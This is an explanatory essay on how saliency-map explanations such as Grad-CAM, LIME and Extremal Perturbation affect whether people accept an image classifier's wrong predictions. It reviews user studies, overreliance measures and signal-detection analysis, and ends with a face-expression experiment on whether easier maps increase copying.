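# How saliency maps lead people to repeat an AI model's mistakes, and whether easy-to-read explanations make it worse

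## What a saliency map shows, and how copied errors are measured

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image or text that most affected an AI model's prediction. Image classifiers compute their labels through millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow, so researchers developed saliency maps to give people some view of what drove the result. They hoped that people who could see which part of a photograph mattered could tell a sound prediction from an unsound one.

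In a well-known early example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), Google's image classifier Inception misclassified a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Its top label was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. LIME, the method the paper introduced, highlighted the patches of the photograph that led to the wrong label, including the fretboard. The fretboard is part of the guitar, but both kinds of guitar have one, so highlighting it doesn't help a viewer tell which label is right. A viewer who only glances at the highlighted patches can easily accept "electric guitar".

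Ribeiro and colleagues did not test how viewers reacted to this picture, but they wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)", and they meant this as a point in its favour. Some trust in the classifier is defensible, because a model that confuses two guitars because of the fretboard deserves more confidence than one that relies on the background. But the same picture can also lead a person to accept this particular label, which is false.

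The general claim examined here is that people who see saliency maps agree with a model's wrong predictions more often than people who see only the predictions. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of user studies, Müller (2024) makes the stronger claim that this happens particularly when the maps are easy to use. Testing the stronger claim requires comparing easier maps with harder ones, because comparing maps with no maps can test only the general claim.

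### How attribution methods compute a map

An attribution method is the algorithm that computes a saliency map. An image classifier scores each possible class and predicts the one with the highest score. The attribution method takes one image and one class, and calculates how much that class's score depends on each part of the image.

The most direct way is to take a gradient. Suppose the score for class $c$ were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$. The size of each pixel's weight would then measure how much that pixel matters. The score of a deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of that approximation, which are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

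$$w = \left. \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0}$$

Each number in $w$ is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and, for colour photographs, kept the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel. The whole map takes a single backward pass through the network, so the method is very fast. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. The map covers only small changes, so it doesn't show whether those pixels produced the score in any fuller sense. Dropping the signs also means that a pixel can be equally bright on the map whether brightening it in the image would raise or lower the score.

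Grad-CAM appears more often in user studies than any other attribution method; Müller found it in 57.4% of the 68 studies in the review. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records where in the image some pattern turned up (fur, say, or part of a wheel). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to these grids instead of the pixels. Averaging the gradient over all $Z$ cells of feature map $A^k$ gives one weight per feature map:

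$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The weight is large when more of that pattern would push the score for the class up. Grad-CAM then adds the feature maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative result to zero (the operation ReLU):

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

For example, if a grid cell contains only two patterns, and "fur" has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.5 while "sky" has a value of 3 and a weight of −0.4, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The cell stays dark, because only areas with net evidence for the class light up. For VGG, a common image network, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map looks like a soft blob of colour. Selvaraju and colleagues also offered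 a sharper variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation. This older method draws crisp outlines, but they are nearly the same whichever class the user asks about.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It cuts the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies in which a random selection of patches has turned grey, and records the model's probability for the chosen class on every copy. If the probability of "electric guitar" tends to collapse when the fretboard goes grey, the fretboard mattered. To put numbers on this, LIME fits a simple weighted sum $g$ to the results by minimising

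$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z) \left( f(z) - g(z') \right)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches are switched on, $f(z)$ is the model's probability, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Capping the number of patches in the sum keeps the explanation short, and Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten for the guitar photograph. The final picture shows the patches that count in favour of the class and greys out everything else. The same procedure works on text, with words in place of patches. Its inventors conceded that it cannot explain some models' behaviour. For example, a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro" responds to the tone of the whole image, which switching patches on and off cannot express.

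All of these methods compute the map for whatever class the user names. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for the eye to notice, until VGG-16 assigned more than 99.99% probability to "airliner" and practically none to either animal. When they requested maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", Grad-CAM still highlighted the dog and the cat. This is a sign of robustness, as they said, but it also means that a map can accurately highlight an object even when the model has not recognised it.

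A viewer usually sees only the map for the class the model predicted, so when the prediction is wrong, the map shows the evidence for the wrong answer and none of the evidence for the right one. In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed four photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and wrote that with the maps "these mistakes seem justifiable". This is useful to an engineer who wants to know why a model failed, but it may give someone who doesn't yet know that it failed a reason to agree with it.

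### Overlays and masks

The same attribution can be shown as an overlay or a mask. An overlay lays translucent colours over the full photograph (some studies print the coloured map beside it, which is much the same). A mask hides all but the most relevant areas. In Müller's example, a Grad-CAM heatmap tints an entire photograph of a lighthouse, while other panels show only the 5% of the image that an attribution method ranked highest.

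Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs so that a network would mislabel them, then asked crowd workers whether the network's label was relevant to the picture. The workers did this in two rounds, three days apart. In one they saw the whole photograph, and in the other they saw only the eight patches that LIME ranked highest, with the rest masked. In one example, the network labels an altered photograph of a jeep "ambulance", and the highest-ranked patches include a red cross.

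When a mask hides almost everything but a red cross, a viewer has a decent reason to agree that "ambulance" fits. An overlay would highlight the same cross but leave the jeep around it visible. Agreement could therefore rise under a mask because of what the highlighting suggests or because the mask hides contrary evidence. Under an overlay that evidence stays visible, so a rise in agreement has more to do with how people use the map. In a masking study, a control mask of randomly chosen patches, equal in size, would help separate the two causes because it hides just as much without pointing to anything in particular. Without such a control, results from masks are fairly weak evidence of how a heatmap over a complete X-ray would affect a doctor.

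### Judging the image or judging the model

User studies also differ in the tasks they give people. In an image-focused task, the person judges the image, for example by naming the bird or deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. In an AI-focused task, the person judges the model, for example by predicting its output or finding its bias. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 54.4% used AI-focused tasks, 39.7% used image-focused ones, and the rest used both.

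*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) is a clear example of an AI-focused study. Its 64 participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each prediction, they could study twelve similar photographs and the network's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. They predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps.

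The paper also includes a photograph in which the network detected a train that was not there. The map highlights rail-like edges in the lower part of the picture, and a map from a correctly recognised train also highlights the lines below the train. Someone asked to predict the network's output can learn from this that rail-like edges trigger the label "train", and can answer "train" for the next photograph that has them. That answer is correct if the network gives the same label, even if the photograph contains no train. In that case, someone asked what the photograph contains who gave the same answer would be repeating the network's mistake. A good result in an AI-focused study is therefore no evidence that maps protect people from copying the AI's mistakes.

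These categories overlap somewhat. Müller classifies the yes-or-no question that Stock and Cisse asked their workers as an AI-focused task that measures agreement with the AI. But the workers could answer only by looking at the picture, and a "yes" to a false label is the error that a study of copying is meant to count.

### Counting copied errors

A copied error is a wrong human answer that matches the model's wrong prediction on the same case. If a model labels a lynx "tabby cat" and the viewer answers "tabby cat", that counts as a copied error; a viewer who answers "cougar" has made an independent mistake. Overreliance is the corresponding rate, the probability that a person accepts the prediction given that it is wrong:

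$$\text{overreliance} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{prediction wrong})$$

A person who meets 40 wrong predictions and accepts 16 of them has an overreliance of 40%.

That figure alone doesn't show the effect of saliency maps, because people in many settings favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence even when it comes without an explanation, as with cockpit warnings and spell-checkers. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. To measure what the map adds, a study needs a baseline in which comparable people see the same images and predictions without the map. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Only 13.2% of the 68 recorded how often people agreed with the AI, while 77.9% recorded how accurate people were, so few of the studies measured copying directly.

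A further baseline, in which people work without AI, guards against coincidence, because some viewers would have called the lynx a tabby on their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) made a similar comparison, though not with saliency maps. It compared people's accuracy with and without help on 122 items, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the model's top two candidate answers raised people's accuracy well above the unaided level on the items the AI got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the others. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. That is plausible, but a drop in accuracy on the items the AI got wrong would be stronger evidence of copying than the lack of a gain.

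Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases in which the person's first decision differs from the AI's prediction, and counts how often people switch to the prediction when it is wrong. These measures come closer to showing that the advice caused the error, but they require the person to answer once before seeing the prediction. A study that shows the image and label together, as Stock and Cisse did, can measure only the simpler acceptance rate. Figures from the two kinds of study are not comparable, because the strict measures leave out everyone who would have been wrong anyway.

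How often people accept wrong predictions should also be compared with how often they accept correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, distinguishes accepting incorrect advice (over-reliance) from rejecting correct advice (under-reliance), and warns that agreement alone can look like good reliance when people are merely complying with an accurate system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how little overall agreement reveals. Suppose a model makes two right predictions and one wrong one. A person who follows both right predictions and corrects the wrong one has 66.7% agreement and 100% accuracy. A person who follows the wrong prediction and one of the right ones, but overrides the other, also has 66.7% agreement but only 33.3% accuracy.

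All of these rates depend on knowing which predictions are wrong, but the reference labels used to decide this can be wrong too. Stock and Cisse showed crowd workers photographs that a network called ResNet-101 had misclassified according to ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The workers saw no explanations of the network's predictions. For 39.76% of these supposed errors, all five workers who saw the photograph accepted the network's label. They usually had good reason to, because the predicted object was in the picture. For example, "wing" is a fair description of a photograph whose official label is "airliner". A study that counted such answers as overreliance would be measuring how narrow ImageNet's labels are.

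The problem is worse in medicine, where experts disagree about borderline images. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found an over-reliance rate of 15.6% across 50 images when it scored people's answers against the dataset's original labels. Excluding 23 ambiguous images lowered the rate to 11.4%, and rescoring the remaining 27 against an independent radiologist standard lowered it to 7.8%, with no change in people's answers. The study counted 354 instances of over-reliance if a single borderline grade meant "negative" and 533 if it meant "positive". A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the labels. This is less of a problem when one study compares answers with and without maps on the same images.

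### Better judgement or readier acceptance

A map could raise the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong predictions, which makes it hard to tell from the raw percentages whether people have become better or worse at judging predictions. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, can separate a change in how well people distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones from a change in how readily they accept predictions overall. As an invented example, suppose that people accept 80% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones without a map, and 88% and 52% with one.

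The theory assumes that every prediction seems right to the viewer to some degree. This impression is stronger on average for correct predictions than for wrong ones, though the two overlap. The viewer accepts a prediction when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this definition for people who work with decision aids. A $d'$ of zero means the viewer cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Response bias, written $c$, describes where the threshold lies, and a negative value means the viewer tends to accept predictions whatever their quality.

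Both follow from the two acceptance rates. Let $H$ be the share of correct predictions that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong ones, which is the overreliance. The function $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left( Z(H) + Z(F) \right)$$

Without the map, $d'$ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 and $c$ is −0.29. With it, $d'$ is 1.17 − 0.05 = 1.12 and $c$ is −0.61.

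| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong predictions accepted (overreliance) | 40% | 52% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Response bias $c$ | −0.29 | −0.61 |
| Team accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 76% | 80% |
| Team accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 70% | 68% |

These viewers tell right from wrong predictions about as well as before, so their sensitivity has hardly changed, but they have become more willing to accept any prediction. The same shift of the threshold raised acceptance by 12 points for wrong predictions and only 8 for correct ones, because acceptance of correct predictions was already at 80%, close to the ceiling. If the map had helped people to judge, acceptance might have risen to 88% for correct predictions and fallen to 28% for wrong ones, which would have raised $d'$ to 1.76 and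 left $c$ at about −0.30.

The formulas fail when someone accepts every wrong prediction or none, because $Z$ is then infinite. This happens easily in studies that show each person only a few errors. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies the usual correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with $(n - 0.5)/n$ and a rate of 0 with $0.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. The resulting estimates are rough. With five wrong predictions, for example, a person who accepted all five counts as having accepted 90%.

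Whether readier acceptance does any harm depends on how good the model is. Assume a yes-or-no task, in which rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer and rejecting a correct one gives the wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, the accuracy of person and model together is

$$pH + (1 - p)(1 - F)$$

The map raises the share of correct final decisions from 76% to 80% when the model is right 80% of the time, but lowers it from 70% to 68% when the model is right half the time. In this example, the map makes no difference when the model is right 60% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a fuller formula that also includes the person's own accuracy, and reaches a similar conclusion, that leaning towards accepting the AI's answer can help when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurt when it is less accurate.

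With the better model, accuracy rose only to 80%, which that model would have scored with nobody checking it. Copied errors also increased, from 8 to 10.4 in every 100 cases. Accuracy and overreliance therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the map helped.

The choice of test images can also change the result. To get enough errors to study, an experimenter may select photographs so that the model is wrong on half of them. A map that improves viewers' accuracy on an ordinary mix of cases would then appear to lower it, even though the same viewers accept the model's answers just as readily.

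## Do saliency maps make people accept wrong predictions?

Saliency maps sometimes make people accept wrong predictions, but the totals in Müller's review of 68 user studies can't settle the question on their own. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit, 29.8% a harmful effect and 70.2% no effect. These add up to more than 100% because one study can count in all three groups, for example if maps helped with some images, hurt with others and made no difference to the rest. Müller warns that the percentages show only whether a study found an outcome, not how large or consistent it was. The review also set no quality threshold, and only 52.9% of its studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Its literature search dates from February 2024.

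The 29.8% is 14 studies, and only some of them involved people copying the model's errors. In one, experts looking for mines in sonar images were no more accurate with the maps and took longer. A finding of no effect doesn't rule out copying, because most of the studies measured accuracy, which can stay the same while copying increases.

Müller split the studies by task and by whether the AI was right, and found that in AI-focused tasks maps helped mostly when the prediction was wrong, while in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was correct. This pattern is plausible. Someone predicting a model's output may assume that a photograph they find easy is easy for the model too, and a map that highlights an odd area can correct that assumption. Someone naming the object needs to know where to look, but the map for a wrong label highlights the evidence for that label.

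The evidence for the image-focused half of this pattern is fairly weak, though. Müller cites five papers for it. One, on eye disease, found that maps helped doctors only when the AI was correct. The other four found that maps can teach novices to tell similar categories apart, such as species of butterfly. That finding doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong, and Müller's table classifies the relevant experiments in two of those four papers as AI-focused. The pattern is a reason to suspect copying in image-focused tasks, but it doesn't measure it.

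Müller cites five more papers for the claim that maps can raise agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. In one, by Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, an extended kind of map raised agreement, but Müller's table lists no effect for ordinary maps. The other four measured different things, and not all of them are good tests of whether a map makes people copy the AI.

### When a mask hides the rest of the photograph

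Stock and Cisse found that crowd workers agreed with wrong labels more often when they saw only the parts of a photograph that LIME ranked highest. The experiment used adversarial images, which are photographs altered to mislead a network. The alterations cut the accuracy of the network, ResNet-101, from 77.31% to 7.96%. Workers agreed with 22.01% of the network's predictions on these images when they saw the whole photograph and with 30.80% when they saw only LIME's top eight patches.

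Müller considers this harmful because people agreed more often with a network that the alterations had fooled, but Stock and Cisse considered it a benefit. They treated a prediction as correct if at least four of the five workers who judged it said the label was relevant to the picture. By this measure, the network's error rate on the altered images fell from 92.04% to 76.78% when workers saw whole photographs, and to 70.68% when they saw the patches. They concluded that explanations soften the impact of misclassifications on the user.

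This favourable reading fits some images. The network labelled one image "tripod", and the patches revealed the object that supported that label. Workers who had missed the object in the full scene were right to change their minds, because the question was only whether the label was relevant.

It fails for others. For labels such as "torch" and "honeycomb", Stock and Cisse say that the patches created an ambiguous context in which the label looked plausible. Workers who saw the whole photograph had mostly rejected these labels. The scoring rule is a serious problem here because it counts a prediction as correct once enough people accept it, so any display that persuades people will improve the network's score, even if it persuades them of something false. Stock and Cisse describe both effects but don't say how many images showed each, so we don't know how much of the 8.79-point rise came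 from people copying the network's errors.

I would not attribute even that part to highlighting alone, because the patches also hid the evidence against the label, and no group saw randomly chosen patches for comparison. Stock and Cisse also report no comparable figures for correct predictions, so we can't tell whether the patches made people worse at judging labels or just more willing to accept any label. Their result shows that a heavily cropped picture can make a false label plausible.

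### When the whole photograph stays visible

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran a better test in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, with 320 lay people recruited online. Of these, 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. On each trial, a person saw the full photograph, the label that a network called ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence in that label. The person then answered yes or no to whether the label was right, so anyone who accepted a wrong label copied the network's error.

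Each person used one of five displays throughout:

- The baseline group saw only the photograph, the label and the confidence score.
- The Grad-CAM group also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.
- The EP group also saw a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, an attribution method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score. Its highlights are narrower than Grad-CAM's.
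- The control group also saw a heatmap that a different program had computed without using ResNet-34 at all.
- The similar-photographs group saw no heatmap. They saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the new photograph according to the network's internal features.

For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues chose 150 photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled and 150 adversarial images that it had also mislabelled. The network was therefore wrong on two-thirds of the images, compared with about 27% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They didn't tell participants which images they had altered.

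The supplement to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* gives people's accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled natural photographs. Subtracting their accuracy on the mislabelled ones from 100% gives the overreliance. The rate for adversarial images takes one more step. These images made up about a third of what people saw, so accuracy on them is approximately

$$A_{\text{adversarial}} \approx 3A_{\text{all}} - 2A_{\text{natural}}$$

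For the ImageNet group with similar photographs, this estimate is 75.06%, and Nguyen and colleagues report 75.07%, so the estimate seems good. The last column of the table uses it, and all figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and display | Accuracy on all images | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted, natural photographs | Wrong labels accepted, adversarial images (estimate) |
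|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no map | 72.4 | 85.6 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 89.1 | 40.6 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, EP | 73.9 | 86.7 | 39.7 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, control heatmap | 72.1 | 83.8 | 39.6 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet, similar photographs | 76.1 | 89.3 | 36.7 | 24.9 |
| Dogs, no map | 61.7 | 75.1 | 58.3 | 31.5 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 60.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 35.3 |
| Dogs, EP | 56.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 41.4 |
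| Dogs, control heatmap | 61.7 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 32.8 |
| Dogs, similar photographs | 57.2 | 79.6 | 67.0 | 41.9 |

The saliency maps made almost no difference to how often people accepted wrong labels for everyday objects. On natural photographs, people accepted about 39% of them without a map and about 40% with either map. They may have accepted slightly fewer of the adversarial labels with EP.

On dogs, EP raised acceptance of wrong labels by about 9 points for natural photographs and about 10 for adversarial images, while Grad-CAM raised it by about 2 and 4 points. Each figure for wrong labels on natural photographs comes from about 300 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points even if we treat every judgement as independent. The rise with EP is therefore probably real, but the rise with Grad-CAM could easily be chance. The paper's significance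 tests, which cover accuracy on all images, are consistent with this. EP users were significantly less accurate on dogs than the baseline group, and Nguyen and colleagues report no significant difference between Grad-CAM and the baseline on either dataset.

The EP group also accepted more of the correct dog labels, 79.0% compared with 75.1%. In signal detection terms, they were more willing to accept any label (response bias $c$ was −0.63 compared with −0.44) and somewhat worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones (sensitivity $d'$ was 0.35 compared with 0.47).

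EP raised acceptance of the network's errors whether its confidence was low, medium or high. Nguyen and colleagues grouped errors on natural dog photographs by the network's confidence. For errors made with less than 30% confidence, acceptance rose from 33.0% without a map to 41.1% with EP. For errors made with 40% to 60% confidence, it rose from 67.2% to 77.8%, and for errors made with at least 80% confidence, from 74.1% to 84.8%. Since acceptance was already this high without a map, EP users would probably have accepted most of the same wrong labels without EP.

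The results differ between the datasets because most people know what a balloon looks like and can reject the label if there is no balloon in the photograph. Few can tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog, so they have less basis for rejecting the network's label. However, self-reported familiarity doesn't explain much. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each trial whether they knew the class. In the baseline group, accuracy on dogs was 61.9% for breeds people said they knew and 61.6% for the rest. Perhaps people who know a breed by name still can't distinguish it from similar breeds.

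I am less sure how large the effect would be elsewhere because of two features of the design. Before every question, participants in all groups, including the baseline, read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three sample photographs of it, which is more help than most users of an image classifier get. The researchers also excluded people who did badly on ten check questions, five of which had clearly wrong labels. One mistake was enough for exclusion in the ImageNet experiment, while participants in the dog experiment could make two and stay in. The check questions looked like the rest of the test and used the same displays, so the ImageNet results leave out anyone who accepted an obviously wrong label because of a heatmap, and may therefore hide some copying of the model's mistakes.

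Knowing how the maps work does not seem to protect people much. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. The Grad-CAM experts accepted 14 of 46 adversarial labels, or 30.4%, about the same as the estimate for lay people with the same display. The study had only five experts in the Grad-CAM group and no expert group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the maps caused any of those errors.

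### Whether any heatmap would have the same effect

A heatmap might persuade people simply because it looks technical. The control heatmap helps test this. It came from PoolNet, a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph. PoolNet doesn't use ResNet-34 or its label, so its heatmap is the same whether ResNet-34 calls a dog a collie or a sheepdog. Participants didn't know this. In the training phase, the screens for all three heatmap groups described the red regions as the reason for the AI's guess.

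On ImageNet, people accepted 39.6% of wrong labels on natural photographs when shown the control heatmap, compared with 40.6% and 39.7% for the real saliency maps, Grad-CAM and EP. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three either. The real maps' information about ResNet-34 therefore made no detectable difference to these decisions.

On natural photographs of dogs, people copied fewer of the model's errors with the control heatmap (53.8%) than with no heatmap (58.3%). The difference is within the margin of error, but it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that any coloured overlay makes people more trusting. The gap of nearly 14 points between the control heatmap and EP is much larger than chance would easily produce, so what a heatmap highlights must matter in this task.

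Nguyen and colleagues looked through examples and suggested why. Grad-CAM and EP often highlighted a dog's face, which made a wrong breed look well supported. The control heatmap usually covered the whole body or irrelevant areas, so people tended to disregard the AI. This is an interpretation of selected examples, and the study didn't deliberately vary the highlighted region. People also rejected more correct labels with the control heatmap, accepting 71.2% of the correct dog labels, the lowest figure for any display, so it didn't necessarily improve their judgement.

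On ImageNet, the similar photographs gave the best overall accuracy and the lowest acceptance of wrong labels. If the network labels a bee eater as a lorikeet, for example, the mistake is easy to see beside photographs of three real lorikeets, whose colours are quite different. On dogs, the similar photographs raised acceptance of wrong labels about as much as EP did, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one. Both saliency maps and similar photographs led people to accept more wrong labels when the wrong answer closely resembled the right one and people lacked the knowledge to tell them apart.

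ImageNet's narrow labels also affect these results. Nguyen and colleagues examined the medium-difficulty photographs that people had misjudged when shown similar photographs, and found that about 63% had debatable official labels. For example, one photograph was officially labeled "spider web", but the most prominent thing in it was a large spider. Debatable labels affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between displays.

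### More copied errors can come with higher accuracy

Because the test images contained so many errors, Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if each type of natural photograph appeared as often as it does in the full datasets. They multiplied people's accuracy on each type by that type's share of the dataset and added the results. The network mislabels 17.5% of the dog photographs they used for this estimate.

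Applying their weights to the figures for each display gives these results for dogs. The last row represents a hypothetical person who accepts every label without looking.

| Display | Correct decisions per 100 photographs | Copied errors per 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 76.5 | 11.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 79.8 | 11.2 |
| EP | 76.0 | 12.8 |
| Control heatmap | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Similar photographs | 82.9 | 12.5 |
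| Accept every label | 82.5 | 17.5 |

EP barely lowers overall accuracy, because its users gain almost as much by accepting more correct labels as they lose by accepting more wrong ones. Measured by accuracy, the similar photographs go from one of the worst displays to the best, even though their users still copied more errors than the baseline group did. Those users were only 0.4 points more accurate than if they had blindly accepted every label. This display would satisfy someone who cares only about the number of correct decisions, but not someone who employs people to catch the network's mistakes, since its users miss 12.5 out of 17.5.

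Grad-CAM looks even better on ImageNet with realistic proportions, where it raised people's accuracy from about 84.8% to 88.8%. Almost all of this gain came from photographs that the network had labelled correctly with high confidence. People accepted 92.2% of these labels without a map and 98.0% with one. The map reduced needless scepticism but did practically nothing to help people spot errors. This fits Müller's finding that maps help in image-focused tasks when the AI is correct.

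### Judging a prediction by its explanation alone

If maps for wrong predictions look as convincing as maps for correct ones, people can't use them to find errors. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods. Grad-CAM produces heatmaps, as does BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree instead match parts of the image to patches from training photographs.

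Kim and colleagues left out the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge of, for example, birds. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, people saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

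The 60% doesn't measure how much copying the maps cause, because there is no baseline without explanations. Adding one would be hard, since a person who sees neither a label nor an explanation has nothing to judge. Leaving out the labels also keeps viewers from catching errors in the usual way, by noticing a mismatch such as a heatmap over a wing with the label "dog". The rate might therefore be lower in ordinary use, at least for familiar objects. Two of the four methods don't produce saliency maps, so these headline figures are only weak evidence about saliency maps in particular.

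The 40% figure seems more useful to me. It suggests that the explanations carried some information about which prediction was correct, but not much. Müller notes that the maps in this study and two others looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions. Such maps reassure viewers about equally in both cases, so they should make people more willing to accept predictions but not much better at judging them.

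People still liked the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose between a model with explanations and a more accurate model without them. On average, participants wanted the model without explanations to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate, depending on the setting, before they would switch to it. So users' preference for a system with maps is poor evidence that the maps help them catch its mistakes.

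In an experiment that Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues published in 2023, people classified images of digits. According to Müller's summary, saliency maps did not make them more accurate. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the maps agreed more often with predictions that the AI was unsure about, and less often with predictions that it was confident about. Confidence scores did help people match their agreement to the AI's confidence.

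This could lead people to copy more mistakes without changing how often they agree with the AI overall. In an invented example, an AI makes 50 confident predictions, 90% of them right, and 50 unsure ones, 60% of them right. Without maps, people accept 45 of the confident predictions and 25 of the unsure ones. With maps, they accept 40 and 30. The total is 70 either way, but if people can't tell right from wrong within each group, the number of wrong predictions they accept rises, on average, from 14.5 to 16.

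The same shift would help if the AI's worst mistakes were its confident ones. Müller reports that when the AI was confident but wrong, people in this experiment did better with saliency maps than with explanations that used example images. This is consistent with maps making people less willing to agree with a confident AI. Agreeing with a low-confidence prediction is also not necessarily overreliance, because the prediction can be correct. The experiment is better evidence that maps can misdirect people's agreement than that they make people copy more errors.

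## Do easier maps lead to more copying?

Only a few studies bear on this question, and most of them varied something other than ease. Müller's review cites three papers for its claim that people replicate the AI's errors particularly when the maps are easy to use, but two of them did not set out to vary ease. Stock and Cisse compared cropped photographs with whole ones, and *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* compared several displays without measuring how easy people found them. The latter paper did suggest that people rejected more labels with the control heatmap because the heatmap's quality was poor, but it proposed this explanation after the results were known.

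The claim therefore depends mostly on an experiment with photographs of faces. Biessmann and Refiano (2019) compared three attribution methods in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*. The method that people used most successfully also led them to agree most often with the model's wrong answers. Elsewhere in the review, Müller describes this more cautiously, as a suggestion that easy-to-use explanations can be "more seductive".

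### Recognising an emotion from a few pixels

Biessmann and Refiano asked 62 crowd workers whether faces looked angry or happy, two of the seven expressions in the extended Cohn-Kanade photo collection. The researchers chose expressions because they wanted a task in which people had to recognise a pattern rather than find an object. In most photo collections, a map can look good just by highlighting the right object.

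The model was EmoPy, an open-source program that classifies facial expressions. It correctly classified about 59% of the collection's 114 angry and happy faces. Labeling every face "happy" would have been right for 60.5% of them, because 69 were happy.

The three attribution methods were the plain gradient (Simonyan et al.), guided backpropagation, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit at each layer among the neurons that contributed.

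Biessmann and Refiano used each method to rank the pixels of a photograph of a face by importance, then masked all but the highest-ranked ones. Each person saw the photograph in ten steps, from the top 5% of pixels to the top 60%, and at each step answered "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". With ten faces, three methods and ten steps, each person gave 300 answers. The researchers designed the session to take about ten minutes, or roughly two seconds per answer.

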